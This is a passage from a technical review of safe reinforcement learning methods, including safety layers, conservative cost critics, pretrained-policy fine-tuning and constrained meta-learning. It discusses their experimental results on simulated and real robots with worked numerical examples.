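Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees and the limit is 25. One unit of the first control raises the temperature by 1 degree, and one unit of the second raises it by 2, so g = (1, 2). The policy proposes the action (1, 1), which would raise the temperature to 27 degrees. The excess is 2 and gᵀg is 5, so λ = 0.4 and the corrected action is (0.6, 0.2), which brings the temperature to the 25-degree limit. If the proposed action is already safe, λ is zero and the action is left unchanged.

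Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball in a bounded space and two with a spaceship between walls, and repeated each ten times. No training run with the layer had a violation. When they penalised the agent for approaching the boundary instead of using the layer, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every penalty margin they tried. The layer also sped up learning, and on the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. Hitting a wall ended the episode, so agents without the layer rarely got far enough to earn the reward.

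These results assume that the machine responds smoothly and that an action taken one or a few steps ahead is enough to avert harm. A heavy vehicle on ice would break the second assumption. Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by making the layer correct actions slightly before the machine reaches the real boundary. Their formula also handles only one active constraint, although *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges several constraints into one smooth function and still obtains a formula. Ray and colleagues caution that such corrections can be sensitive to how the designer defines the actions. In the example above, measuring one control in different units would change which correction is smallest.

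The most important assumption is that earlier data is available. Unlike Lagrangian training and CPO, the layer protects the agent from the first step of reinforcement learning, but only because its network has already trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. Those episodes ended when the agent crossed a boundary, and the count of zero violations excludes them. Dalal and colleagues argue that real plants already have such data because a cautious backup controller takes over whenever operation gets close to its limits.

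Generating the data by repeating one random action throughout each episode made the network's predictions more accurate but the layer worse at protecting the agent.

### Overestimating danger on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes much less. Its method needs only a safety signal that is 1 when the robot fails catastrophically and 0 otherwise. It doesn't need earlier data, a model of the robot or a continuous safety signal. The limit χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode.

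The previous section described how cost critics come to underestimate cost. This method pushes the error the other way by adding a term to the critic's training loss:

α · (average Q_C over recorded actions − average Q_C over the policy's actions)

Q_C is the estimated probability of failure. Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data, and α sets the strength of this effect. If the policy favours an action that the robot has rarely tried, the estimated probability of failure is therefore higher than the data supports.

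Before each step, the algorithm draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is below a threshold. If none qualifies, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate. After each batch, the algorithm updates the policy with a trust region and a Lagrange multiplier, using the critic's inflated risk estimates in place of ordinary ones.

With high probability, the failure probability after an update is at most

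χ + ζ − m/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ζ is sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and m is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage. The last term is the one from CPO's bound. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, m would have to be about 14 times ε to cancel it, which would make for an extremely pessimistic critic.

In simulations with traps to avoid, blocks to push and a four-legged robot to keep upright, the method reduced failure rates during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. CPO also eventually came close to zero failures, but it took much longer than the conservative critic.

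The safety critic did not prevent the first failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few even with χ set to zero, and the failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. They attribute this to errors in the newly initialised critic. An untrained critic's estimates are arbitrary, so the action with the lowest estimate out of 100 is probably no safer than the rest. They write that "0 failures is impossible" when the agent has only a failure signal to learn from.

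### The Safety Gym comparison of 2019

CPO's early advantage over Lagrangian training did not hold in a larger test. Ray, Achiam (the first author of the CPO paper) and Amodei compared the methods on all 18 Safety Gym environments with dangers, repeating each run three times. They combined Lagrangian training with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which limit the size of each policy update in different ways. The table gives averages relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost and scores 1 on each measure. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit of 25.

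| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97 to 98 per cent of PPO's excess cost, compared with about 41 per cent for CPO. The Lagrangian methods also had much lower cost over training as a whole, so their lagging multipliers added less cost on average than CPO's errors did. OpenAI described the result as "overturning a previous result in the field". Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new environments were harder than those in the original study.

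The Lagrangian methods achieved this but earned less reward, and the drop was largest with the four-legged robot. On that robot, PPO with a multiplier earned no reward on average and TRPO with a multiplier earned only 0.054. CPO earned 0.552 but ended with slightly more excess cost than PPO without a multiplier. None of the constrained methods trained the robot to walk both well and safely.

The comparison was not entirely fair to CPO. Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had used to offset approximation errors. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that better settings might exist. The cost rate can hide early spikes, so we can't tell from these figures which method had the smaller early spike.

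### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer results make the 2019 ranking look less general. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tested safe learning algorithms on problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. CPO, TRPO with a multiplier and FOCOPS were the most stable overall in balancing reward against violations. All three learn from fresh data and keep each new policy close to the previous one. This suggests that small policy updates may matter more than whether an algorithm adjusts its multiplier gradually or recomputes it each time.

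*CSPO* describes C-TRPO, a 2025 method that changes how the distance between policies is measured so that the trust region contains only safe policies. Because the region always includes the current policy, the method assumes that this policy is already safe. According to *CSPO*, trust-region methods still require a lot of computation in practice and are sensitive to approximation errors.

Research on Lagrangian methods has mostly focused on the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues show that the classic rule and the PID rule are both special cases of their controller, which they have tested only in simulation. *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) had earlier automated the choice of the cost limit as well, because a badly chosen limit leads to poor policies. Its algorithm adjusts the limit according to how well the policy performs. This saves tuning, but the limit no longer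 represents how much harm a person has decided to accept.

The strongest protection early in training comes from layers that use a known model of the robot. ATACOM, which Magliano and colleagues extended in 2026, assumes that the designer knows the robot's equations of motion and can write each constraint as a function k(s) that must not exceed zero. For a minimum height, k(s) would be the minimum minus the robot's current height. As the robot nears a boundary, ATACOM scales down the part of the robot's action that would take it across the boundary, but doesn't restrict movement along the boundary.

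The original version also scaled down movement away from the boundary, so a robot near it had difficulty moving away. With *directional constraints*, the layer first compensates for the robot's natural drift. It then calculates whether the proposed action would raise or lower each k(s), and ignores every constraint whose value would fall. The safety guarantee stays the same, because the change affects only actions that were already safe.

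Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated air hockey and on a drone following a target around an obstacle, with 15 repetitions. The robots learned faster with directional constraints on all tasks. Violations were close to zero with both versions, and usually lower or about the same with directional constraints. The exception was a small increase in the first epochs of training, because the looser layer lets an untrained robot move more. The guarantee also assumes a perfect model. In the most realistic air hockey task, the model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller, so Magliano and colleagues say that faster movements may cause small violations.

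Such layers support the claim that constraints can work with any starting policy. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies ATACOM to the output of large pretrained robot-control networks, correcting their actions without safety-specific fine-tuning. In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) compute the permitted actions from the live state of the robot's controller. Their method provably satisfies the constraints and uses no learned model of them. But a robot's internal sensors can't locate obstacles, so they add a learned model that processes observations such as images from a depth camera on the wrist.

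*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines a learned critic with a correction formula like that of Dalal and colleagues. This could help prevent harm that develops over many steps, but the critic still has to learn what is dangerous.

### Learning about harm by causing it

The main objection to this approach is that an algorithm that learns about danger from costs has to incur them first. Ray and colleagues raise it against their own baselines, writing that standard algorithms that discard old data "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A policy that has learned to avoid hazards stops producing data about them, and later updates may lead it back to them. Storing past experience helps with this repetition but not with the first accident. Honari and colleagues, for example, keep unsafe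 transitions in a separate buffer so that one accident can inform many updates.

The strength of the objection depends on the cost signal. If cost is 0 until the robot enters a hazard and 1 afterwards, the robot learns nothing from a near miss. A continuous signal provides information much earlier. For example, a cooling system can learn how its controls affect temperature while it is still five degrees below the limit. The safety layer can therefore in principle learn from data that contain no violations, but only about dangers that somebody has thought to measure.

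The usual reply is that many harms are mild and repeatable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that people and animals regularly fail, learn quickly from their mistakes and then act cautiously in risky situations. Honari and colleagues trained a robot arm on the physical hardware, where it learned to carry a mug of coffee to another cup and pour it. A spill or a collision counted as a violation. A spill does little harm and somebody can wipe it up, so it makes sense to set a limit above zero and let the arm learn from a few spills.

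The reply is convincing for spilled coffee, but it doesn't justify a first collision with a person. Some tasks are also too hard to learn by failing, even when the failures are recoverable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that their method needs further assumptions to work when a robot struggles just to stay stable. For their own walking task, they started with a controller they had already trained to keep the robot standing, rather than a random policy.

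## Starting from a pretrained policy

With a pretrained policy, the most dangerous part of learning can happen away from the real robot. The collisions happen in a simulator or come from earlier recordings, and the real robot never has to drive at random. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) compare this to children learning to walk, who fall often and later apply what they learned in unfamiliar places. A robot could gain similar experience at low speed, under human supervision, in simulation, or from records of past car accidents.

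Starting from a pretrained policy would address two causes of early cost spikes. The policy could avoid hazards before its first update, and the cost critic would already have learned from dangerous states. Pretraining could also supply the safe initial policy that Achiam and colleagues' stricter update requires.

Recorded data never covers every situation, so the policy usually has to keep learning after deployment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training on recorded data, evaluating the result cautiously, and then fine-tuning under strict monitoring. It warns that this is "not a loophole around safety", because a policy that collects new data has to meet the same requirements as any other learner.

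Developers can carry over more than the policy:

- Marvel starts from the old policy and its critics, corrects the critics, and then trains all of them further.
- SQRL uses a pretrained cost critic to block dangerous actions.
- FOSP carries over a *world model*, a learned simulator of the robot's surroundings, together with the old policy.
- SaGui keeps the old policy as a fixed guide while a new policy learns.

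### How plain fine-tuning goes wrong

The simplest approach is to load the pretrained policy and critics into an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm and continue training. Chen, Wei and colleagues tried this in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, with a cost limit of 20. On BallCircle, where a ball has to circle without leaving a safe zone, the pretrained policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates its cost had dropped to 0, but its reward had fallen by two-thirds, to 55. A policy trained from scratch had a cost of 89 at that point, so starting from the pretrained policy did avoid a high cost.

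On HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, the pretrained policy started with a cost of 17. After 800 updates its cost was 181, nine times the cost limit. The policy trained from scratch still had a cost of zero because it had barely learned to run.

Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critics. An algorithm that learns only from recordings can't test whether an unfamiliar action is safe, so it usually raises the estimated cost of such actions on purpose, which ordinary online training doesn't do. Most recorded steps are safe and have a cost of zero, so the critic learns to predict almost no cost for familiar actions. Both errors push the policy to stay close to the recordings.

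Suppose a familiar action has an estimated future reward of 5 and a cost of 0. An unfamiliar one has a future reward of 9 and a true cost of 1, but the critic estimates its cost at 20. With a cost multiplier of 0.65, the unfamiliar action is better, at 9 − 0.65 × 1 = 8.35 against 5. But the algorithm scores it at 9 − 0.65 × 20 = −4, so the robot avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

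Wrong estimates can also raise cost. Chen and colleagues compared the critics' ranking of recorded actions with a ranking based on simulated outcomes. On their measure, 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The cost critic scored −0.43 on CarRun, so actions with low estimated costs tended to have higher costs in simulation. A policy update based on that critic can make dangerous actions more likely.

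The multiplier is a separate problem. It sets the weight of cost relative to reward, and the right weight depends on the rest of the objective, which changes between pretraining and fine-tuning. On BallCircle, pretraining on recorded data with one algorithm ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, whereas fine-tuning needed about 0.65. At 1,500, reward has almost no influence on the policy. Under the ordinary update rule with a learning rate of 0.01, even a policy with zero cost would lower the multiplier by only 0.2 per update, so it would take about 7,500 updates to come down. The experiment lasted 500 updates.

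Starting the multiplier at zero brings back the spike, because reaching 0.65 at the same learning rate takes a total overshoot of at least 65, however skilled the first policy is. Cost stayed under control when Chen and colleagues set the initial multiplier by hand, but they used a value they had already found to work by experiment.

### Correcting the critics and the multiplier

Marvel addresses the two problems separately. Its first step, *value pre-alignment*, takes place before the robot moves. It holds the pretrained policy π_0 fixed and retrains both critics on the recorded data, without the penalty on unfamiliar actions. The target for the cost critic is

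c + γ · (Q_C(s′, a′) − α_C log π_0(a′ | s′))

where a′ is an action drawn from π_0 in the next state. The logarithm raises the estimate where the policy is uncertain, and the constant α_C controls by how much. The reward critic has a target of the same form, with a larger constant to encourage exploration.

On BallCircle, this correction raised the ranking score to 0.83 for both critics on recorded actions. It worked less well on randomly chosen states and actions, where the CarRun scores were only −0.01 for the reward critic and 0.13 for the cost critic. The correction is therefore weakest for unfamiliar actions, which the robot is about to try.

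The pretrained critics still contain useful information. When Chen and colleagues discarded them and trained new ones on the same recordings, the final policy on BallCircle had a reward of about 1 and a cost of 51. With the corrected critics, it had a reward of 604 and a cost of 19.8.

The second step, *adaptive PID control*, extends the multiplier rule of Stooke and colleagues:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + I + K_D · D)

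Here e is the smoothed excess over the limit, I is the accumulated excess, and D is the recent rise in cost. Unlike the original rule, Marvel's version adjusts the weights during training, so the response is strong when cost is far above the limit and gentler once cost is under control. It multiplies K_P by 1 + κ(c̄ − d)/c̄, where c̄ is the recent average cost and κ is a small constant. With d = 20 and κ = 0.1, an average cost of 40 raises K_P by 5 per cent, and an average of 10 lowers it by 10 per cent.

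Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks with five repetitions each. The table gives reward and cost on six of the tasks after the first fifth of fine-tuning.

| Task | Pretrained policy, before fine-tuning | Marvel | Plain fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 580 / 19.2 | 55 / 0.0 | 171 / 88.9 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 276 / 5.8 | 346 / 22.1 | 1,056 / 75.4 |
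| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 331 / 18.8 | 73 / 71.1 | 49 / 16.4 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 538 / 17.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 337 / 74.3 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 39 / 0.0 |

Marvel was within the cost limit on all six tasks, both at this point and at the end. Two of the pretrained policies exceeded it before fine-tuning began, even though the pretraining algorithm took cost into account. Both corrections also seem necessary. With value pre-alignment alone, cost took much longer to fall, and with the adaptive multiplier alone, learning stalled much as it did in plain fine-tuning.

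These figures leave out the start of fine-tuning, when a spike is most likely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cost may spike at first. On BallCircle and CarCircle, Marvel came close to its best performance within 20 updates, so a spike could easily be over before the first measurement in the table. In another test, they pretrained the CarRun policy with a different algorithm. Its cost was 17 before fine-tuning, 60 a fifth of the way through, and 19 at the end, so fine-tuning made a safe policy temporarily unsafe.

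Marvel therefore doesn't meet the definition of safe exploration, but it does seem to reduce the cost of learning. For any given total cost during fine-tuning, it reached a higher reward than the other methods. This comparison excludes the cost of collecting the recordings.

### A cost critic trained where failure is tolerable

The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues allowed quite a few failures early on because it started untrained. SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, trains a similar critic beforehand, in an environment where failures are tolerable. The only safety signal is I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped an object and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

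Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

so its output estimates the chance of a later failure, with distant failures counting for less. On the new task, the policy gives zero probability to every action whose estimate is above a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. The critic knows nothing about reward, so it can in principle serve many tasks in which the same things count as failure.

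The discount γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen in 22 steps has an estimate of 0.9^22, or about 0.098. This is below ε, so the filter allows the action. The filter would therefore intervene too late for a heavy vehicle that needs 30 steps to stop.

The critic's estimates also depend on how the robot behaves after the action. If the training data include runs from the early random policy, the critic rates even a careful action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already blocks risky actions.

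SQRL had substantially fewer falls and drops than earlier methods, and learned faster, in tests on simulated navigation, a walking four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand that turns objects. But pretraining still has to include failures for its critic to learn from.

### Practising inside a world model

A world model lets a policy train on predicted runs. In *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025), the model turns a camera image into a compact description of the scene, then predicts how an action will change that description and what reward and cost will follow. Cao, Xin and colleagues first train the model and a policy on recordings. They also estimate u(s), the probability that the policy will violate a constraint after state s. The policy update weights reward by 1 − u(s) and cost by u(s), so it puts more weight on avoiding cost where a violation is more likely.

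Cao and colleagues write that fine-tuning such a policy directly usually makes it perform worse and less safely. FOSP instead freezes the old policy and trains a new one beside it. At each step, each policy proposes an action. The algorithm scores each proposal by its estimated reward minus its estimated cost, after scaling both, and favours the higher score. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.3 and the setting that controls randomness is 0.1, it picks the higher-scoring action 88 per cent of the time. This is a much weaker safeguard than a filter, because a high estimated reward can outweigh a high estimated cost, and the algorithm sometimes picks the lower-scoring action.

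The simulated tests used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot sees only small first-person images. The recordings came in equal parts from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. The table shows cost per episode before and after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning. SafeDreamer is an earlier world-model algorithm with safety constraints, and DreamerV3 ignores cost.

| Task | FOSP | SafeDreamer | DreamerV3 |
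|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 1.5 → 0.02 | 82.3 → 85.1 |
| PointButton1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 4.5 | 167.7 → 157.9 |
| PointPush1 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 17.8 → 0.12 | 30.9 → 26.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 8.6 → 0.3 | 367.1 → 290.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 0.7 → 0.09 | 231.0 → 287.9 |

FOSP's target is an expected cost of zero, which is stricter than the limit of 25 in most Safety Gym experiments. Both cost-aware methods were below 25 before and after fine-tuning. SafeDreamer's costs were nearly as low as FOSP's, so the two-policy scheme is probably not the main reason for the low costs. However, FOSP earned more reward on every task.

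A test on a real robot arm was less reassuring. The arm had to reach a target without hitting types of obstacles that did not appear in its recordings. Cao and colleagues ran 20 trials at each stage of three tasks.

| Share of trials with a collision | Before fine-tuning | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Task 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Task 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Collisions were no more common during fine-tuning than before it, so there was no sign of a spike. But the arm still hit something in eight or nine of every 20 trials while it learned. With so few trials, a difference of 10 percentage points is only two collisions.

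When most of the pretraining recordings were safe, the final policy was too aggressive and often violated the constraints, apparently because the world model had too few examples of danger to learn to predict it. When most were unsafe, the policy was too cautious. Good pretraining data therefore have to include a fair number of unsafe recordings, which is a serious drawback if the data come from physical machines.

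### Keeping the old policy as a guide

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, pretrain a guide, SaGui, to protect the learner. SaGui trains in a controlled environment with a cost signal but no information about the later task. It earns reward for moving as far as possible at each step while staying within the cost limit, so it learns to move around safely without heading anywhere in particular.

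A new policy, the student, then learns the actual task. The student controls each episode until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The student also earns a bonus for actions that the guide would probably take. The Lagrange multiplier weights this bonus, so the student imitates the guide more closely when its behavior is unsafe and is freer to pursue reward when it is safe.

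The guide provably stays safe on the new task under two main conditions. The new cost limit must be no stricter than the old one, and anything the guide can't observe, such as the goal's position, must not affect future cost.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* reports experiments on three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten repetitions each. The cost limit is 5 for a fixed layout with one hazard, 8 for a car among four hazards and four vases, and 25 for a layout that changes every episode. CPO and a Lagrangian method, both trained from scratch, exceeded the limit early in training. SaGui stayed within it throughout, as did only one other method, which had help from a policy that was already expert at the task.

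Yang, Simão and colleagues also pretrained CPO and the Lagrangian method with a cost limit and the same reward for movement, then fine-tuned them on each task. This did not improve safety during training and sometimes seemed to do harm. The guide had gone through nearly the same pretraining as the Lagrangian method, so the pretraining itself is very unlikely to be the cause. More likely, fine-tuning overwrites the cautious policy, whereas a fixed guide remains available. Yang, Simão and colleagues suspect that the pretrained agents had trouble adapting to a new reward, especially when they kept their old reward critic. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding about misleading critics.

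Safety also depends on when the guide is in control. Chen and colleagues tested JSRL, in which the pretrained policy starts each episode and then hands over to the learner. On BallCircle its cost was 138 after the first fifth of training and 165 at the end, against a limit of 20. The unsafe behavior came after the handover, when the guide was no longer in control. SaGui switches to its guide after the first cost, which is good enough if the limit allows several unsafe steps, but useless if the first one is fatal. Wendl and colleagues' method SOOPER also uses a pretrained policy as a fallback, but switches to it based on predicted costs.

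Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, point out that earlier fine-tuning methods don't account for the cost the robot has already incurred in the current episode. Their algorithm, designed for robotic hands, subtracts that cost from the limit and compares what remains with the estimated future cost of the guide's action and the learner's. Suppose the limit is 25 and the hand has incurred 20, leaving 5. If the estimated future cost is 8 for the guide's action and 4 for the learner's, the algorithm picks the learner's. This makes sense because a guide trained on recordings can be wrong in new situations. However, the estimates come from a new critic trained during fine-tuning, so they are least reliable at the start.

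### Policies trained on reward alone

One objection to starting from a pretrained policy is that many existing policies were trained without a cost signal, so they were never trained to avoid unsafe actions. The DreamerV3 results support this. Pretraining gave the robot useful skills, but its cost before fine-tuning was between 31 and 367, and further training on reward changed it little.

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adds caution after pretraining. The researchers first trained policies to copy high-reward recordings regardless of cost. On all 12 simulated tasks, these policies' costs were 1.9 to 9.8 times the limit. The researchers then adjusted each policy with 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones, without any new interaction with the environment.

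Their method adapts *direct preference optimisation*, a technique for fine-tuning language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each recorded state s, it compares a safer action a⁺ with a less safe one a⁻ and increases

log [π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − log [π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)]

where π_ref is the original policy. In a safe recording, the recorded action is a⁺ and the current policy supplies a⁻. In an unsafe recording the roles are reversed. A second term rewards the policy for copying the safe recordings, and without it reward collapsed early in training. The labels are rough, since an action from the current policy may well be safer than the recorded one.

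After this adjustment, cost was below half the limit on 11 of the 12 tasks and 1.23 times the limit on the other, CarCircle. Simply copying the safe recordings left cost above the limit on six tasks, so the comparison with unsafe behaviour seems to help. Averaged over the 12 tasks, normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, and on BallRun it fell by more than half, so Verma and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the policies keep their original performance.

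PREFINE shows that a reward-trained policy can become much safer before it controls a real machine, if someone has recorded and labelled some unsafe behaviour. It doesn't test whether the policy would stay safe during further training. A developer who fine-tuned the policy for reward would again have to choose a multiplier and train a cost critic, since PREFINE produces neither.

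## Starting from a meta-learned policy

Unlike ordinary pretraining, meta-learning accounts for how a policy will change once fine-tuning begins. The algorithm repeatedly adapts a starting policy to different tasks and adjusts that starting policy according to how well the adaptation goes.

Whether a meta-learned starting policy makes learning safer depends on which policies' costs the training objective includes. The original method ignores cost. Later methods limit the cost of the adapted policies, and some also limit the cost of the starting policy or of every episode during adaptation.

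### Training for performance after an update

The best-known method is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Write θ for the parameters of the starting policy and J_i(θ) for the reward that a policy with those parameters earns on task i. Pretraining on many tasks solves

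maximise over θ the average of J_i(θ)

whereas MAML solves

maximise over θ the average of J_i(θ_i′), where θ_i′ = θ + α∇J_i(θ)

Here ∇J_i(θ) is the direction of change in θ that raises the reward on task i fastest, and α is the step size. The parameters θ_i′ therefore belong to the policy after one update on task i. Training consists of two nested loops:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of tasks.
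2. In the inner loop, it runs the starting policy on each task for a few episodes and makes one update, which gives θ_i′.
3. It runs each adapted policy on its own task for some new episodes.
4. In the outer loop, it changes θ so that the adapted policies would earn more reward. It then discards them and draws new tasks.

On a new task, the robot needs only the inner loop.

The two objectives can lead to very different starting policies. Suppose a policy has a single parameter x and receives a reward of −x² on task A and −4(x − 3)² on task B. Pretraining gives x = 2.4, close to the best value for task B, because an error of the same size reduces reward four times as much on B as on A. With α = 0.1, MAML gives x = 0.6. One update closes 80 per cent of the gap to the best value on task B but only 20 per cent on task A, so starting near A's best value gives a higher total reward after the update.

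| | Pretrained start (x = 2.4) | MAML start (x = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward on both tasks before the update | −7.2 | −23.4 |
| Total reward after one update | −3.7 | −1.2 |

MAML's starting policy is much worse before the update, but the objective measures only performance after it. This would still be true if the reward included a penalty for cost, so MAML could produce a starting policy that hits many hazards in its first batch of episodes, as long as one update corrected this behavior.

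Finn and colleagues tested MAML on simulated running robots that had to work out the target speed or direction from the reward. None of the tasks included a cost. Starting from the policy MAML trained, the robots did well after two or three updates, each based on 20 or 40 episodes. They adapted much faster than robots pretrained on the same tasks, and in some cases pretraining was worse than a random start.

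The exact outer-loop gradient takes a lot of computation because θ_i′ depends on θ through a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. A *first-order* version leaves these out and treats the inner update as if it shifted θ by a fixed amount. On one image classification benchmark with a single example per class, this lowered accuracy only from 48.7 to 48.1 per cent and made the network computation about a third faster. But the first-order version loses information. In the example above, it would give x = 1.5 because it doesn't account for updates correcting errors faster on task B.

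### Cost limits in both loops

Constrained MAML (C-MAML) adds cost limits to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not injure people, even while adapting to an unfamiliar kitchen.

In the inner loop, C-MAML adapts the starting policy π to each task p with a constrained algorithm. The adapted policy π_p approximately solves

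maximise J_r,p(π_p) subject to J_c,p(π_p) ≤ d_p

where the subscript p marks the reward, cost and limit of that task. Daaboul and colleagues used TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier for this step and also showed that CPO works. The outer loop then solves

maximise over π the average of J_r,p(π_p), subject to the average of J_c,p(π_p) − d_p being at most 0

This constraint applies to the adapted policies. But on a new task the robot has to run π itself before it has any adapted policy. The practical version of C-MAML therefore adds a second constraint, on the average cost of π across tasks. With one multiplier for each constraint, the outer loop maximises the average over tasks of

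J_r(π_p) − λ(J_c(π_p) − d) − η(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier η is unrelated to the learning rate for which earlier sections used the same letter.

Daaboul and colleagues justify the second constraint by pointing to their first-order shortcut. An exact gradient would account for how changing π alters the constrained inner updates, including their trade-off between reward and cost. The shortcut drops this information about safety, and the η term compensates by penalising the starting policy's cost directly.

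This is only part of the reason. In the one-parameter example, exact MAML produced a worse starting policy than the first-order version, with a total reward before the update of −23.4 compared with −11.3. Exact gradients help the outer loop improve the adapted policies, but they don't penalize the starting policy's cost. A safe first batch therefore requires the second constraint with either kind of gradient.

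If different tasks have conflicting constraints, there may be no starting policy that is safe on all of them. The practical algorithm avoids this by using the same cost and limit, such as a rule against twisting a joint too far, for every task. One cost critic can then learn from the starting policy's runs on all the tasks, and each new task begins with a copy of this critic. During meta-training, each task's multiplier also starts from a shared learned value. C-MAML can therefore address all three causes of early spikes: an uninformed policy, an untrained cost critic and a multiplier that starts at zero.

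To test η, Daaboul and colleagues trained one version with an adjustable η and another with η fixed at zero. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among ten hazards and ten vases in 106 layouts, with a cost limit of 5. During meta-training, the adjustable version kept cost at a safer level, without the large swings seen in the fixed version. During fine-tuning, both versions sometimes exceeded the limit, but the adjustable one stayed within it more consistently. The results are reported as curves and a histogram, without violation rates, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

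One reason for the remaining violations may be that both constraints apply to averages over tasks. A starting policy with a cost of 0 on nine tasks and 40 on the tenth averages 4, which is within the limit of 5. Daaboul and colleagues give the full cost history for two layouts. On one of them, the C-MAML policy's cost was 9.9 before any update and 31.2 after the third update, and it reached zero only after the tenth update.

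### A bound that depends on the starting policy

C-MAML has no proof that a better start reduces violations. *Meta-SRL*, short for meta-safe reinforcement learning, does have one, though it covers only the policy that training returns. It builds on an algorithm called CRPO, from Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, which has no Lagrange multiplier. In each iteration, CRPO does the following:

1. It trains critics for the current policy and uses them to estimate the policy's cost.
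2. If the estimate is at most the limit plus a small tolerance, it adds the policy to a list and makes one update to increase reward.
3. Otherwise, it makes one update to reduce cost.

At the end, CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from the list.

On two simulated balancing and swinging tasks, CRPO brought cost below the limits much faster than a Lagrangian method, even though Xu and colleagues had tuned the learning rate of that method's multiplier. CRPO responds to a violation immediately, whereas the multiplier started at zero and had to grow first. Xu and colleagues also prove that the returned policy's expected violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations, whatever policy CRPO starts from.

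Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this result that shows the role of the starting policy π_0. After M steps of CRPO with step size α, the returned policy π̂ satisfies

J_c(π̂) − d ≤ (2/(αM)) · KL(π*‖π_0) + αB

in expectation. Here π* is the best policy that meets the constraints, and the KL divergence is an average over the states that π* visits. The constant B depends on the size of the problem. The same bound applies to the reward that π̂ gives up compared with π*.

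A large step size makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is α = √(2·KL/(MB)), which gives

J_c(π̂) − d ≤ 2√(2B · KL(π*‖π_0)/M)

The bound is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose there are four actions and π* always takes the same one in a given state. The KL divergence is then −ln p, where p is the probability that π_0 assigns to that action.

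| Starting policy | p | KL divergence | Bound relative to uniform start | Steps needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Good start | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Misleading start | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.82 | 3.3 |

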